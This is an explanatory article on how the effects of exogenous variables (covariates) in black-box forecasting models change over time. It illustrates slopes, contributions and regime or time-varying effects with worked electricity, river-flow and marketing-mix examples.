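# How the effects of exogenous variables change over time in black-box forecasting models

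## What is the effect of an exogenous variable on a forecast?

A forecasting model predicts future values of a series, such as hourly electricity demand, from its past values. Many models also accept exogenous variables, often called covariates. These are inputs other than the series' own past, such as the outside temperature, a planned price, or a marker for public holidays. A covariate's effect is the difference it makes to the forecast. In the simplest models, a single number describes this effect. For example, a demand model with a temperature coefficient of −0.4 lowers its forecast by 0.4 units for each extra degree, whether it is January or July.

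Neural networks and other flexible models have no single parameter that gives the effect of temperature, and the effect may differ from one hour to the next. They are black boxes in this narrow sense, even though anyone who has the model can read every parameter. Users still need to know the effect. Power grid operators, for example, want to confirm that a model responds sensibly to cold weather and holidays before they rely on it (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*).

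### What the forecaster receives

At time t, the forecaster has the target series from y(1) to y(t) and must predict the next H values, y(t+1) to y(t+H). The value h steps ahead, y(t+h), has horizon h.

Past-only covariates stop at t, as a measured river level does. Known-future covariates run on to t+H, because the user can supply their values for the whole forecast period: holidays, planned promotions, a weather forecast. Dai, Bader and Gysi (2026), in *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*, build this division into Darts, an open-source forecasting library, where the user hands over past and future covariates separately. It changes the problem that the model solves. As Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *WhatIf-Bench*, set it out, a forecaster without future covariates estimates

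P(future target | past target, past covariates)

and a forecaster with them estimates

P(future target | past target, past covariates, future covariates).

The extra term makes scenarios possible. A planner can enter a mild week and then a freezing one, and compare the two forecasts.

A "known" variable is one for which the model receives a value, but that value can be wrong. *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (Olivares, Challu and colleagues, 2021), a study of electricity prices, includes day-ahead forecasts of load and wind generation among its covariates, and these forecasts can be wrong. Hertel and colleagues used reconstructed past weather as if it had been a perfect forecast, so they treat their accuracy figures as an upper bound on what an operator would get.

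Covariates tend to help more when their future values are known. *t0* (2026), a report on a pretrained forecasting model of that name, puts the gain from adding covariates on a public benchmark at 6.3 points of skill where future values were available and 2.7 points where the covariates were past-only. The two figures come from different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It gave Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Amazon, a covariate that was an exact copy of a randomly wandering target. With the copy's future values, the model forecast the target almost perfectly. It failed to use the same information when it came through a past-only covariate that ran ahead of the target.

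### From one coefficient to none

The usual linear starting point is the ARX model: an autoregression, meaning a regression of a series on its own past, with an exogenous input added. With one covariate and one past value of the target it reads

y(t) = c + b·x(t) + φ·y(t−1) + ε(t)

where c is a constant, φ is the share of the previous value that carries over, and ε(t) is the part that nobody can predict. The coefficient b is what most people have in mind when they speak of the effect of x. In the terms of *Multivariate Models*, a chapter of an online time-series textbook, it is the slope of the prediction surface in the direction of x.

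However, b is the effect of x(t) only for a given value of y(t−1). *Autoregressive moving-average model with exogenous inputs* (Hamaker and Mulder, 2026) shows that a one-unit change in x today also changes y tomorrow by b·φ, through today's y. If b = −0.4 and φ = 0.5, one extra degree at a single step lowers the forecast by 0.4 at that step, 0.2 at the next and 0.1 at the one after. If the extra degree lasts, it lowers the forecast by 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7, and eventually 0.8, which is the magnitude of b/(1−φ). For this reason, *The ARIMAX model muddle* (R-bloggers, 2010) recommends a model in which the covariate acts on y directly and only the error term carries over from step to step. The coefficient is then the whole effect, and the post finds that the two models forecast about equally well.

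With a linear model, we need to explain which effect the coefficient represents. But a short list of numbers still describes all of the variable's effects, and those numbers are the same on every date and at every temperature.

Nonlinear ARX keeps the inputs and replaces the weighted sum with a function f:

y(t) = f(y(t−1), …, y(t−p), x(t), …, x(t−q)) + ε(t)

Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, fits polynomial and neural versions of this model to simulated and real machinery. If a polynomial has even one term that multiplies x by the last value of y, no single coefficient gives the effect of x, even though all the coefficients are fixed and visible. For example, let f be 0.5·y(t−1) − 0.4·x(t) + 0.01·x(t)·y(t−1). An extra unit of x then changes the forecast by −0.4 + 0.01·y(t−1), which is −0.2 if the last value was 20 and zero if it was 40.

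A general forecaster takes the same idea as far as it will go:

ŷ(t+h) = f(past target, past-only covariates, known-future covariates; h)

Here ŷ is the point forecast. Many current models produce a range of possible values, and Hertel et al. and Won both take the median as the forecast. A covariate that widens the range without moving the median has no effect on ŷ, although the wider range might matter a good deal to a planner.

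Several kinds of model can serve as f. A recurrent neural network processes the series one time step at a time and keeps a compressed record of the past in its internal state. A transformer uses attention to combine information from many time steps at once, with weights that it recomputes for each set of inputs. A forest averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree uses thresholds, such as whether the temperature is below 12 °C, to assign a case to a group, and returns that group's value. As an input varies, the forest's forecast therefore stays constant except for sudden jumps at the thresholds.

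The effect of an exogenous variable is least tied to the parameters in foundation models. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a foundation model as one that developers pretrain on many series and users then apply to a new series without re-estimating anything. Chronos-2 is an example that accepts covariates. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a transformer with 120 million parameters that alternates between attention along each series and attention across the target and its covariates at the same point in time. Where a future value is missing, as it is for every past-only covariate, the model receives a zero and a flag marking the gap. The parameters stay the same whether the target is river runoff or infectious disease, so they cannot include the effect of temperature on one region's power demand. The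 model infers that effect from the history the user supplies, and a different history can give a different effect.

### Four measures of effect

Without a coefficient, people have to say what they mean by "effect", and they mean at least four things. A small invented example keeps them apart. Let demand depend on the temperature T, in degrees Celsius, as follows:

Demand = 40 + 0.4·max(0, 15 − T) + 0.6·w·max(0, T − 22)

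The weight w is 1 on working days and 0.5 at weekends. Each degree below 15 °C adds 0.4 units of demand for heating. Each degree above 22 °C adds 0.6 units of demand for cooling on working days and 0.3 at weekends. Between the two thresholds, temperature has no effect. Suppose a black-box forecaster has learned exactly this function, and its user sees only the inputs and outputs.

The shape is realistic. *Time of Day Effects of Temperature and Daylight* (Moral-Carcedo and Pérez-García, 2019) models electricity load with two temperature thresholds and lets the response vary over the day. In Hertel and colleagues' data from south-west Germany, the forecasts of two foundation models changed with temperature mainly below 15 °C and more weakly in warm weather, so the example's steep cooling branch fits a place with more air conditioning.

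| Situation | Demand | Local slope, per °C | What-if response to 5 °C more | Contribution against an 18 °C day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C, any day | 44.0 | −0.4 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| 12 °C, any day | 41.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| 18 °C, working day | 40.0 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 30 °C, working day | 44.8 | +0.6 | +3.0 | +4.8 |
| 30 °C, weekend | 42.4 | +0.3 | +1.5 | +2.4 |

The **local slope**, ∂ŷ/∂x, is the change in the forecast per unit of a very small change in one input. It is the closest equivalent to a linear coefficient, but it holds only for small steps. At 12 °C the slope is −0.4, so extrapolating it over five extra degrees gives a drop of 2 units. The forecast drops by only 1.2, because the heating has switched off by 15 °C.

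A **what-if response** avoids that error by computing both forecasts and taking their difference, ŷ(x′) − ŷ(x), with everything else the same. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) explains the distinction geometrically. The slope follows the tangent to the curve at one point, while the difference follows the secant, the straight line through two points on the curve. The two lines coincide in a linear model, but in the demand example they can point in opposite directions. Going from 5 °C to 30 °C on a working day raises demand by 0.8 units, whereas following the tangent for the same 25 degrees would lower it by 10. Won notes that the subtraction also cancels any error common to both forecasts. A what-if response does, however, require someone to specify the alternative value.

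A **contribution** is the part of the model's actual forecast credited to one input, measured from a baseline. At 5 °C, against a baseline day of 18 °C, temperature contributes +4. The contribution is positive because the day is colder than the baseline, even though the slope is negative because warmer air would lower the forecast. If the baseline is instead a day at 0 °C, when demand is 46, the contribution becomes −2 with no change in the model or the weather. The explanations in Darts, as Dai and colleagues describe them, use an average forecast as the baseline. When only one input varies, its contribution is a what-if response computed against the baseline value, but when several vary, a rule is needed to divide their combined effect. For example, cooling adds 2.4 units on a hot weekend but would add 4.8 on a working day, and the rule determines how to divide the 2.4-unit difference between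 temperature and the weekend. The most common rule is the Shapley value, which averages an input's added effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

**Importance** measures the size of an effect without its sign, and usually without its date. Hertel and colleagues add up the absolute contributions over a year of forecasts and report each input's share of the total. For Chronos-2, the shares are about 89% for the past load, 4.5% for the holiday marker and 3.6% for temperature. Inputs with small shares can still improve the forecast. In the same study, all the covariates together reduced the model's mean absolute error from 214 to 156 megawatts, or 27%. They contributed most on particular days, such as those next to a holiday or after a sharp change in the weather, and an annual share averages those days with the rest of the year. Averages of signed effects can mislead because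 positive and negative values cancel. Over three working days in the demand example, at 5 °C, 18 °C and 30 °C, the mean slope is only 0.07, although temperature changes demand by 2.9 units on average.

Which measure to use depends on the decision. An operator who wants to know how the forecast would change if tomorrow were a degree warmer needs the slope, and one preparing for a heatwave needs a what-if response. An analyst explaining why yesterday's forecast was high needs a contribution. Importance suits the common question of whether to keep paying for a data feed. If two reports on the same model give different values for "the effect of temperature", they may have used different measures, which is worth checking before looking for a mistake.

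### Calendar time, lag and horizon

"The effect changes over time" is also ambiguous, because a forecast involves three kinds of time. Calendar time is the date and hour the forecast refers to. Lag is how far back the input value is. Horizon is how far ahead the forecast value is. The local slope of a black-box forecaster can vary along all three, so a full description would need a separate number, ∂ŷ(t+h)/∂x(s), for every forecast date t, horizon h and input time s.

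A plot labelled "effect over time" could show either of two patterns. The ARX model's response of −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 depends only on the lag between the input and the forecast value, so it is the same in every season. In the demand example, only the temperature of the same hour affects demand, so there is no lag, but the effect differs between a winter night and a summer afternoon.

Some forecasting models can represent an input's effect only at the time step when the input changes. TimesFM-2.5, a pretrained model from Google, by default handles covariates through a linear regression on values from the same time step. Won confirmed that the predicted effect of changing an input was an exact linear function of the change at that step. The machines in the test had memory, so they kept responding to a change for many later steps, but the forecast could not include those later responses.

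The target's own history complicates the lag further. In the study by Hertel and colleagues, the effect of temperature on cold days depended mainly on how much it differed from its value 24 hours before. This makes sense for a model that also receives yesterday's load. If yesterday was equally cold, the load history already includes the extra heating, and the temperature input adds little. The effect of the cold is then attributed to the past load, much as part of a covariate's effect in the ARX model passes through φ·y(t−1). The temperature contribution can therefore be near zero in the middle of a long frost, even when there is a great deal of electric heating.

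Calendar time and horizon are easy to confuse. Hertel and colleagues explain only forecasts made at midnight, so that each hour of the year is forecast once. This means noon always has a horizon of about twelve hours. They find a stronger holiday effect during the day than at night. Daytime business activity is the natural explanation, but ruling out an influence of the horizon would require starting forecasts at other hours too.

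### Two meanings of "exogenous"

Forecasters use the word "exogenous" loosely. In *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026), it covers any input beyond the target's own values. In the Python library statsmodels, "exog" is the name for the x variables of nearly every model, and the library's *endog, exog, what's that?* cautions that the name does not always carry the formal meaning. In this usage, a variable is exogenous because the user supplies it and the model does not have to predict it.

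Econometricians define exogeneity more strictly. Hamaker and Mulder call an input exogenous when it is uncorrelated with the current and past residuals, the part of the target that the model leaves unexplained. In *Exogeneity*, Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979) call a variable exogenous for a given purpose if an analyst can take its values as given without losing information relevant to that purpose. Some purposes require more than others, and Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998), in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, discuss three grades. Weak exogeneity is enough for estimating a relationship. Strong exogeneity also requires that past values of the target do not affect the variable, which matters to anyone who fixes the variable's path several steps ahead. Super exogeneity requires that the relationship still hold after a change in how the variable is generated, and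 a policy-maker who plans such a change depends on it.

A shop's price shows how much the two usages can differ. Suppose the manager cuts the price in weeks when she expects few customers. The price is planned a month ahead, so it is a known-future covariate. But it also depends on the demand she expects, and that demand affects sales too, which makes it a confounder. A forecasting model trained on this history may learn that low prices go with low sales. Its local slope for price will then be positive, and it will forecast well as long as she keeps setting prices this way, but the slope does not mean that a higher price would bring in more customers. In a forecast of electricity demand, outdoor temperature is closer to exogenous in the strict sense, because this week's demand does not change this week's weather.

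## Why does the effect change when the model stays the same?

Once training ends, a forecaster is a fixed function f of its inputs. Let u(t) stand for everything the model receives at time t: the past target, the covariates and any calendar markers. The local slope for one covariate x is then

β(t) = ∂f/∂x, evaluated at u(t)

The function depends on time only through u(t), so β(t) can change only when u(t) changes. This can happen in several ways, and one forecaster may combine them all.

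### Curvature and interaction

In the demand example, the temperature slope is −0.4 on a cold day and +0.6 on a hot working day. Plotted over a year, the slope would swing from negative to positive and back only because the temperature changes. People respond to each temperature the same way all year, but a reader could easily mistake the swing for a change in how they use electricity. This dependence of the slope on the input's own level is called curvature. For example, the slope of f = b·x + c·x² is b + 2c·x.

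Neural networks are nonlinear by design. *A Note on Threshold Principle, Artificial Neural Network Connections and Econometric Legacy* (Tong, 2026) gives the basic form of a neuron, which computes a weighted sum z = w·x + b and passes it through the logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the output with respect to x is w·s·(1 − s). With w = 1, the slope is 0.25 at z = 0 but only 0.018 at z = 4, where the output is close to its upper limit of 1 and a further rise in x has almost no effect.

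With an interaction, the slope for one input depends on the value of another. In the demand example, the temperature slope on hot days depends on the working-day weight w. *Semiparametric Local Projections* (2026) gives an economic example, in which the effect of a monetary policy shock on GDP growth depends on the level of government debt. The response varies with debt even though the model's coefficients are constant. The paper distinguishes this from a model whose coefficients switch between expansion and recession, although a plot of the effect over time could look much the same for both.

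### Memory

The other input can also be the past. Rain on dry soil mostly soaks in, while rain on wet soil runs into the river. A threshold autoregression, which Howell Tong introduced in 1977, can represent this. It uses one set of coefficients when some variable is below a threshold and another set when it is above. With rain as a covariate and yesterday's river flow as a sign of how wet the ground is, an invented version could read

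flow(t) = 0.5·flow(t−1) + 0.2·rain(t), if flow(t−1) ≤ 10

flow(t) = 0.5·flow(t−1) + 0.8·rain(t), if flow(t−1) > 10

One more millimetre of rain adds 0.2 to the same day's flow in the dry regime and 0.8 in the wet one.

Today's rain can also determine which regime applies tomorrow. Suppose yesterday's flow was 10 and the forecast is for 20 mm of rain today and 10 mm tomorrow, which gives a flow of 6.5 tomorrow. If 10 mm less rain falls today, tomorrow's flow drops by 1. If 10 mm more falls, today's flow reaches 11, so tomorrow's rain falls on wet ground and tomorrow's flow rises by 7. Economists therefore compute responses separately for different histories and for shocks of different size and sign. *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors* (2025), which uses regression trees for the nonlinear part of its model, reports responses to both a small and a large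 shock. It averages over the observed histories to give one typical effect.

The switch need not be sudden. A smooth-transition autoregression, which Chan and Tong proposed in 1986, blends the two regimes with a weight G between 0 and 1. The common logistic version is

G = 1/(1 + exp(−γ·(z − r)))

where z is the variable that governs the switch, r is the threshold and γ sets how abrupt the change is. The effect of rain becomes 0.2·(1 − G) + 0.8·G. With r = 10 and γ = 1, it is about 0.27 when yesterday's flow was 8, 0.5 at 10 and 0.73 at 12. An exponential version, G = 1 − exp(−γ·(z − r)²), makes the effect depend on the distance from r in either direction, so very low and very high values share a regime. Tong warns that γ is hard to estimate, because only observations close to the threshold carry much information about it. A fitted smooth transition is therefore weak evidence that the real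 change was gradual.

*Threshold autoregression in economics* (Hansen, 2011) reviews 75 papers on threshold models. One of them, by Balke, modelled US output growth together with inflation, the federal funds rate and a measure of credit conditions, and found that shocks moved output more when credit was tight. Another, by Montgomery and co-authors, found that threshold models forecast US unemployment with significantly lower squared errors than linear models during contractions. That comparison did not measure the effect of any covariate. Hansen calls the overall forecasting record of threshold models mixed.

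A recurrent network's internal state is its memory. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) examined this memory's influence in an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that can retain information over many steps. They trained one small LSTM for each of two river basins on 15 years of daily records. Each LSTM predicted a single day's flow from 365 days of weather. They then measured how far back the weather still influenced each day's prediction over about 13 later years.

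In the snowy basin, where 56% of precipitation fell at temperatures below freezing, the influence of past weather reached back less than 10 to 20 days between mid-July and late October. It lengthened through the winter to 140–150 days in April, when the snow from the start of winter was melting, even though the network's weights stayed the same. The measure combines all five weather inputs and relies on a cut-off that the researchers chose to filter out noise, so the seasonal contrast is more informative than the exact number of days. The measure also doesn't show how much flow a millimetre of snow adds.

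In a larger study, *River flooding mechanisms and their changes in Europe*, Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler (2022) examined which inputs mattered. They trained ten LSTMs for each of 1,077 catchments, using the previous 180 days of precipitation, temperature and day length. They kept the 977 catchments where the models were accurate enough, and divided the model output for each of 53,968 annual flood peaks into contributions from the inputs. They then grouped the peaks by similarity and found three patterns. Rain in the last seven days stood out in 49.9% of the floods, earlier rain in 34.6%, and recent warmth, which melts snow, in 15.5%. Warmth tended to raise the peak in the snowmelt group, but earlier warmth tended to lower it in the two rain groups, which is consistent with water evaporating from the soil. About half of the catchments had no single dominant pattern.

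Over 70 years, snowmelt floods became rarer and recent-rain floods more common. Each catchment's ten models stayed the same for every flood, so the trend in the contributions came from the weather inputs, not from a change in the fitted functions.

### A clock among the inputs

Many forecasting models take the date or the hour as an input, so the effect of a covariate can differ between two days with identical weather and load histories. Suppose a model predicts demand as f = (b₀ + b₁·t)·x, where x is temperature and t is time in years. The slope with respect to temperature is b₀ + b₁·t. If b₀ is −0.4 and b₁ is −0.02 per year, one extra degree lowers predicted demand by 0.4 units at the start and by 0.5 units five years later.

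*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) models French demand as a sum of fitted functions and lets effects depend on time in three ways. One term is a surface f(t, temperature), so the temperature curve can drift over the years. The coefficient on the previous day's load has a separate value for each of seven day types. Each half-hour of the day also has its own model, so the temperature effects at 3 a.m. and 8 p.m. come from different functions.

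Formally, a clock is one more interacting variable, but it can stand in for anything that changed with the date during training, such as insulation or the number of electric heaters. A steadily rising t is also outside the training range in every new forecast. With no data from the new period, a linear term continues the old trend in the effect, while a forest holds the effect at the latest value it learned, because t is past the last threshold in every tree.

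### Rescaling of each window

Most modern forecasting networks rescale their inputs before using them. In the usual procedure, as *FreDN* (2025) sets it out, the model subtracts the mean of each series over the supplied window, divides by the standard deviation, makes its forecast on that scale, and then reverses the operation. *NoRIN* (2026) describes the step as near-universal in current designs. It lets one network serve a village and a city, but it also changes the effect of a degree. If the network itself computes g, the forecast is

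ŷ = μ_y + σ_y·g((x − μ_x)/σ_x, …)

and the slope for a future value of x is (σ_y/σ_x)·g′, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each series in the window and g′ is the slope on the rescaled inputs.

Suppose g′ is −0.5 in two windows. In the first, load has a standard deviation of 6 units and temperature has one of 3 °C, so an extra degree lowers the forecast by 1 unit. In the second, load has the same standard deviation but temperature's is 6 °C, so an extra degree lowers the forecast by 0.5 units. A strike that doubled the standard deviation of load would double the temperature effect if g′ stayed the same. Changing a past value of x is more complicated, because it alters μ_x and σ_x and so shifts every rescaled value in the window.

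Rescaling also discards the level. A window averaging 5 °C and one averaging 27 °C become identical inputs if their ups and downs have the same shape, so the network cannot determine from temperature alone whether it is heating or cooling season. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) notes that the mean and scale may be useful for prediction, and proposes removing only part of them.

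### A relation inferred from the history

A model can still recover the direction of the effect by comparing how load and temperature moved together in the window. Covariate-aware foundation models depend on this kind of inference, known as in-context learning. In its simplest form, it would amount to fitting a regression line to the supplied history H and using the slope

b(H) = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

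for the forecast. In the demand example, a winter history gives b = −0.4, and a history of working days above 22 °C gives +0.6. If the history covers only a cool spring and the first heatwave is on its way, the line predicts low demand on the hottest day.

Real foundation models are more flexible than a regression line. Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos-2 partly on artificial groups of series linked by randomly drawn relations, some immediate and some delayed. The model therefore had to infer from each history which relation applied. They later tested it on river flow in 1,582 German catchments without further training. The median score was 0.68 with weather covariates and 0.15 without them, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting the average flow. A general rule that rain raises rivers could account for part of that gain, so the scores do not show how closely the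 inferred relation fits each river.

In one retail example, the promotion is switched on for the whole forecast period, which never happened in the historical data. Chronos-2 forecasts high sales but with a much wider range. This suggests that the history affects both the size of the effect the model predicts and how uncertain the model is about it, though a single series cannot show how general this is.

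In daily use, the history window moves forward with each forecast, so the effect can change from week to week even though nobody has updated the model. Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 past steps, or about 341 days of hourly data, which is less than a full year.

### When the model or the world changes

All the changes so far happen with f fixed. Many organisations also refit their forecasters regularly, and then f changes too. A user who has kept the old model can separate the two. Let β_old and β_new be the slopes before and after refitting. The change in the effect between January and July is

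β_new(July) − β_old(January) = [β_old(July) − β_old(January)] + [β_new(July) − β_old(July)]

The first bracket is the change due to the inputs, and the second is the change due to the refit. If the old model's slope is −0.4 on January's inputs and +0.6 on July's, and the new model's slope on July's inputs is +0.75, then 1.0 of the total change of 1.15 comes from the inputs. Running the new model on January's inputs would show whether the refit changed the January slope by a similar amount.

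*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) cites 2019 work by Nakagawa and colleagues as evidence that, in forecasting stock returns, a network's exposure to factors depends on the market regime. It gives the example of the value factor, which measures how cheap a share is relative to the company's accounts and could be dominant in a recovery but irrelevant or negative in a liquidity crisis. But *Deep Recurrent Factor Model* (Nakagawa, Ito and colleagues, 2019) reports factor contributions for only one month, March 2015, which cannot show a difference between regimes. Nakagawa and colleagues also refitted their LSTM every month on the latest five years of data, so even a full series of monthly contributions would have mixed changes in the market inputs with changes in the model.

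Conditions can also change after a model is trained. Obst and colleagues trained their model of French electricity demand on data from 2012 to August 2019. Its mean error was 1.39% from September 2019 to mid-March 2020, and 4.83% in the first month of the COVID-19 lockdown. It forecast too much demand during the lockdown even though its inputs included the previous day's reduced load. Its fitted curves had not changed, so plotting them would not have revealed the problem. A version that rescales each curve after every new observation and allows for a sudden break at the start of the lockdown reduced the lockdown error to 2.73%.

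The researchers also adjusted the original coefficients by training them briefly on lockdown data. In the model for 8 p.m., only the coefficients on past load moved noticeably. Those for working days fell, Monday's the most, and those for the weekend rose, because every day had come to resemble a Saturday. The effect of temperature may also have changed without showing up in its coefficients, since a few training steps tend to move the coefficients of large-valued inputs most, and load runs to tens of thousands of megawatts.

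With a foundation model, changes in the inputs are harder to separate from changes in the world. As lockdown days enter the history supplied to the model, it can infer a new relation from them without being refitted. The decomposition above would count this as a change in the inputs, although the cause is a change in how people live. Distinguishing such a shift from a fixed curve evaluated at new input values requires evidence from outside the model, and the data may not be enough to do so.

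## Can data tell a changing effect from a fixed curve?

Suppose an input takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four successive weeks, and the target takes the values 1, 4, 9 and 16. A linear model with a time-varying coefficient, y(t) = β(t)·x(t), fits these data exactly if β rises from 1 to 4 by one unit a week. The fixed curve y = x² also fits them exactly, so these data cannot show whether the effect of x grew or only x changed.

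If x falls back to 2 in week five, the curve predicts 4, while the linear model predicts 8 if its coefficient stays at 4 and 10 if the coefficient rises to 5. If x rises to 5 instead, the curve and the linear model with the rising coefficient both predict 25. As long as x keeps rising in this way, comparing forecast errors can't show which model is right.

The effect of x also differs between the models in the weeks that both fit perfectly. In week four, the local slope is 4 in the linear model and 2x = 8 in the curve. One more unit of x would add 4 to the first forecast and 9 to the second. A variable can therefore have very different effects in two black-box forecasters with identical errors, even if an analyst measures both effects correctly.

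### Writing a curve as a changing coefficient

The same method works for any curve f, because setting β(t) = f(x(t))/x(t) makes β(t)x(t) equal f(x(t)) wherever x(t) is not zero. Granger (2008), in *Non-Linear Models*, used a general version of this result to argue that economists might move from nonlinear models to linear ones with time-varying parameters. He called it White's Theorem, after Hal White, who proved it for him.

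Teräsvirta (2017), in *Sir Clive Granger's contributions to nonlinear time series and econometrics*, gives the proof for a series predicted from its own past. Let E(t) be the expected value of y(t) given everything up to t−1, and let e(t) be the remainder. Then

y(t) = E(t) + e(t) = [E(t)/y(t−1)]·y(t−1) + e(t)

and the term in brackets is the time-varying coefficient. The proof requires only that y has a finite mean and has no chance of being exactly zero. It therefore covers the threshold and smooth-transition models of the previous section, as well as models that switch regime at random.

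Granger saw practical advantages in the linear form, including easier interpretation and forecasting several steps ahead. However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable coefficient exists at each time point. If x jumps from 1 to 4 to 2 to 3, the coefficient that reproduces x² makes the same jumps, and its past values don't help predict the next one. Researchers usually have only one observation per period, so to estimate a time-varying coefficient they have to assume that it moves smoothly. With that assumption, the two kinds of model are not always interchangeable.

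### When each model can imitate the other

*Your MMM is Broken* (Dew, Padilla and Shchetkina, 2024) works out when the imitation still succeeds in marketing mix models (MMMs), which use weekly or monthly totals to estimate how advertising affects sales. The distinction matters because an advertiser should keep spending at one best level if the response is a fixed curve, but should vary its spending if the effect changes over time.

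First, suppose the truth is a fixed curve and an analyst fits a time-varying linear model. If β(t) doesn't have to be smooth, the model fits perfectly by setting β(t) = y(t)/x(t), but is useless for forecasting. More realistically, the analyst fits a separate straight line to each short window of data. Dew and colleagues show that each line's slope is approximately f′(x̄), the slope of the curve at the window's average input, plus an error that depends on how sharply the curve bends, plus noise. In the opening example, a line with an intercept has slope 4 in weeks one to three and slope 6 in weeks two to four. These are exactly the slopes of x² at 2 and 3, so the effect appears to grow as the window moves forward.

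The imitation works if the fitted slope changes only a little from one window to the next. This requires a smooth f and an input that moves slowly relative to how sharply f bends. Advertising budgets often move slowly because managers set them by adjusting the previous budget. Many marketing models smooth the input further by replacing spending with a "stock", a weighted average of current and past spending that represents the carryover of advertising from earlier weeks.

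Many firms regularly refit their marketing models on recent data and find that advertising's effectiveness has changed. Dew and colleagues conjecture that some of these changes may come from moving along a single nonlinear curve. The same could happen with any forecaster refitted on a moving window.

Suppose the true effect has a time-varying coefficient β(t), but the analyst fits a fixed curve. Dew and colleagues prove in their appendix that the curve can reproduce the effect if and only if β(t) can be written as a function of the input x, say h(x). The curve is then f(x) = h(x)·x. The condition fails if the same nonzero input occurs at two times with different coefficients, because a single curve would need two values at the same x.

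An input that only rises or only falls, such as a price that has gone up every year, meets the condition because no value occurs twice. The condition also holds if a third variable determines both the input and its effect, provided each input value corresponds to one value of that variable. For example, if the season determines how well advertising works and a retailer sets its advertising budget by season, each budget level may always occur with the same effectiveness.

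### How often the two are confused

To see how common the problem is, Dew and colleagues simulated data from three kinds of effect: a flexible fixed curve, a linear effect with a smoothly changing coefficient, and a Hill curve, which marketing software often uses to represent diminishing returns. They also varied six properties, each at three levels, including the smoothness of the effect, the persistence of spending, the noise and the carryover. This gave 3 × 3⁶ = 2,187 settings, and they generated 100 datasets of 100 periods for each.

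They fitted a nonlinear and a time-varying model to every dataset and tested both on ten held-out observations. A dataset counted as "conflated" if the wrong kind of model predicted those observations at least as well as the right kind. A setting had major conflation if this happened in more than a quarter of its datasets.

| True process | Any conflation, no carryover | Major conflation, no carryover | Any conflation, high carryover | Major conflation, high carryover |
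|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible fixed curve | 81% | 27% | 85% | 30% |
| Time-varying coefficient | 91% | 40% | 99% | 44% |
| Hill curve | 83% | 46% | 92% | 47% |

The figures for any conflation overstate the problem, because one dataset in 100 is enough to count and, with only ten noisy test points, the wrong model will sometimes win by luck. Major conflation is more informative, though luck contributes to it too. Raising the noise from its lowest to its highest level increased the conflation rate by about 23 percentage points.

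Smoother effects raised the rate, as the theory predicts. The increase from the least to the most smooth effects was 19 points when the truth was a flexible curve and 12 when it was a changing coefficient. The evidence on slow-moving inputs is more mixed. Highly persistent spending raised the rate by 13 points when the truth was a changing coefficient but made no detectable difference when it was a fixed curve, even though that is where the theory relies on slow movement. High carryover, which also smooths the input, added only 1.6 points in the fixed-curve case.

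Two models that fit equally well can lead to very different decisions. In one simulated dataset with an S-shaped response, the nonlinear model recommended spending $12,072.60 in the next period and the time-varying model recommended $7,451.50, a difference almost as large as the whole range of past spending. The nonlinear model had captured the steep part of the curve, where extra spending pays off. The time-varying model could not capture it because it assumed that each 1% of extra spending would raise revenue by the same percentage at every spending level.

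Dew and colleagues then fitted both kinds of model to six real datasets: two classic advertising series and recent data for brands of chocolate, pet food, coffee and beer. In all six, the uncertainty ranges for the two models' errors on held-out data overlapped. Overlap is a lenient criterion, because both models predicted the same periods, so comparing their errors period by period might have separated them. For the coffee brand, the allocation based on the nonlinear model put 35% of one week's budget into spot television, while the one based on the time-varying model put nothing there. The researchers estimated that choosing the time-varying allocation would cost $227,000 over 14 weeks if the nonlinear model was right, and that the opposite mistake would cost $61,000.

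Dew and colleagues fit their models with Gaussian processes, a flexible way of estimating unknown functions, but the confusion does not depend on that method. They repeated one example with two other common methods, splines for the curve and a random walk for the coefficient. The average held-out errors were 0.52 and 0.47, with widely overlapping ranges.

### Old input values at new times

The most useful evidence comes from an input that returns to an earlier value. A fixed curve gives the same expected response as before, while a changing coefficient can give a different one. Temperature allows many such comparisons because 12 °C occurs every spring and autumn, but a price that has only risen allows none.

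However, the other inputs have to match as well. In the demand example from the first section, hot weather adds less demand at weekends. An analyst who ignored the day of the week would see two responses to the same temperature and might conclude that the effect had changed over time.

An analyst who controls the input can create the comparison deliberately. Dew and colleagues propose a "maximal separation" test, in which the analyst computes both models' forecasts for a range of inputs and chooses the input where they differ most. In the opening example, with the coefficient held at 4, the forecasts differ by 3, 4, 3 and 0 for inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the analyst would choose 2. After observing the result, the analyst refits both models and chooses again.

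In two simulated series with 48 periods of history, the error ranges of the two models no longer overlapped after two test periods, and the true model had the lower error both times. When the true model was a fixed curve, the test alternated between high and low spending, and a smoothly changing coefficient could not change fast enough to match the swings in the response. When the true model had a changing coefficient, the test kept spending steady for a while. A fixed curve would then predict steady sales, so a drift in sales was evidence against it.

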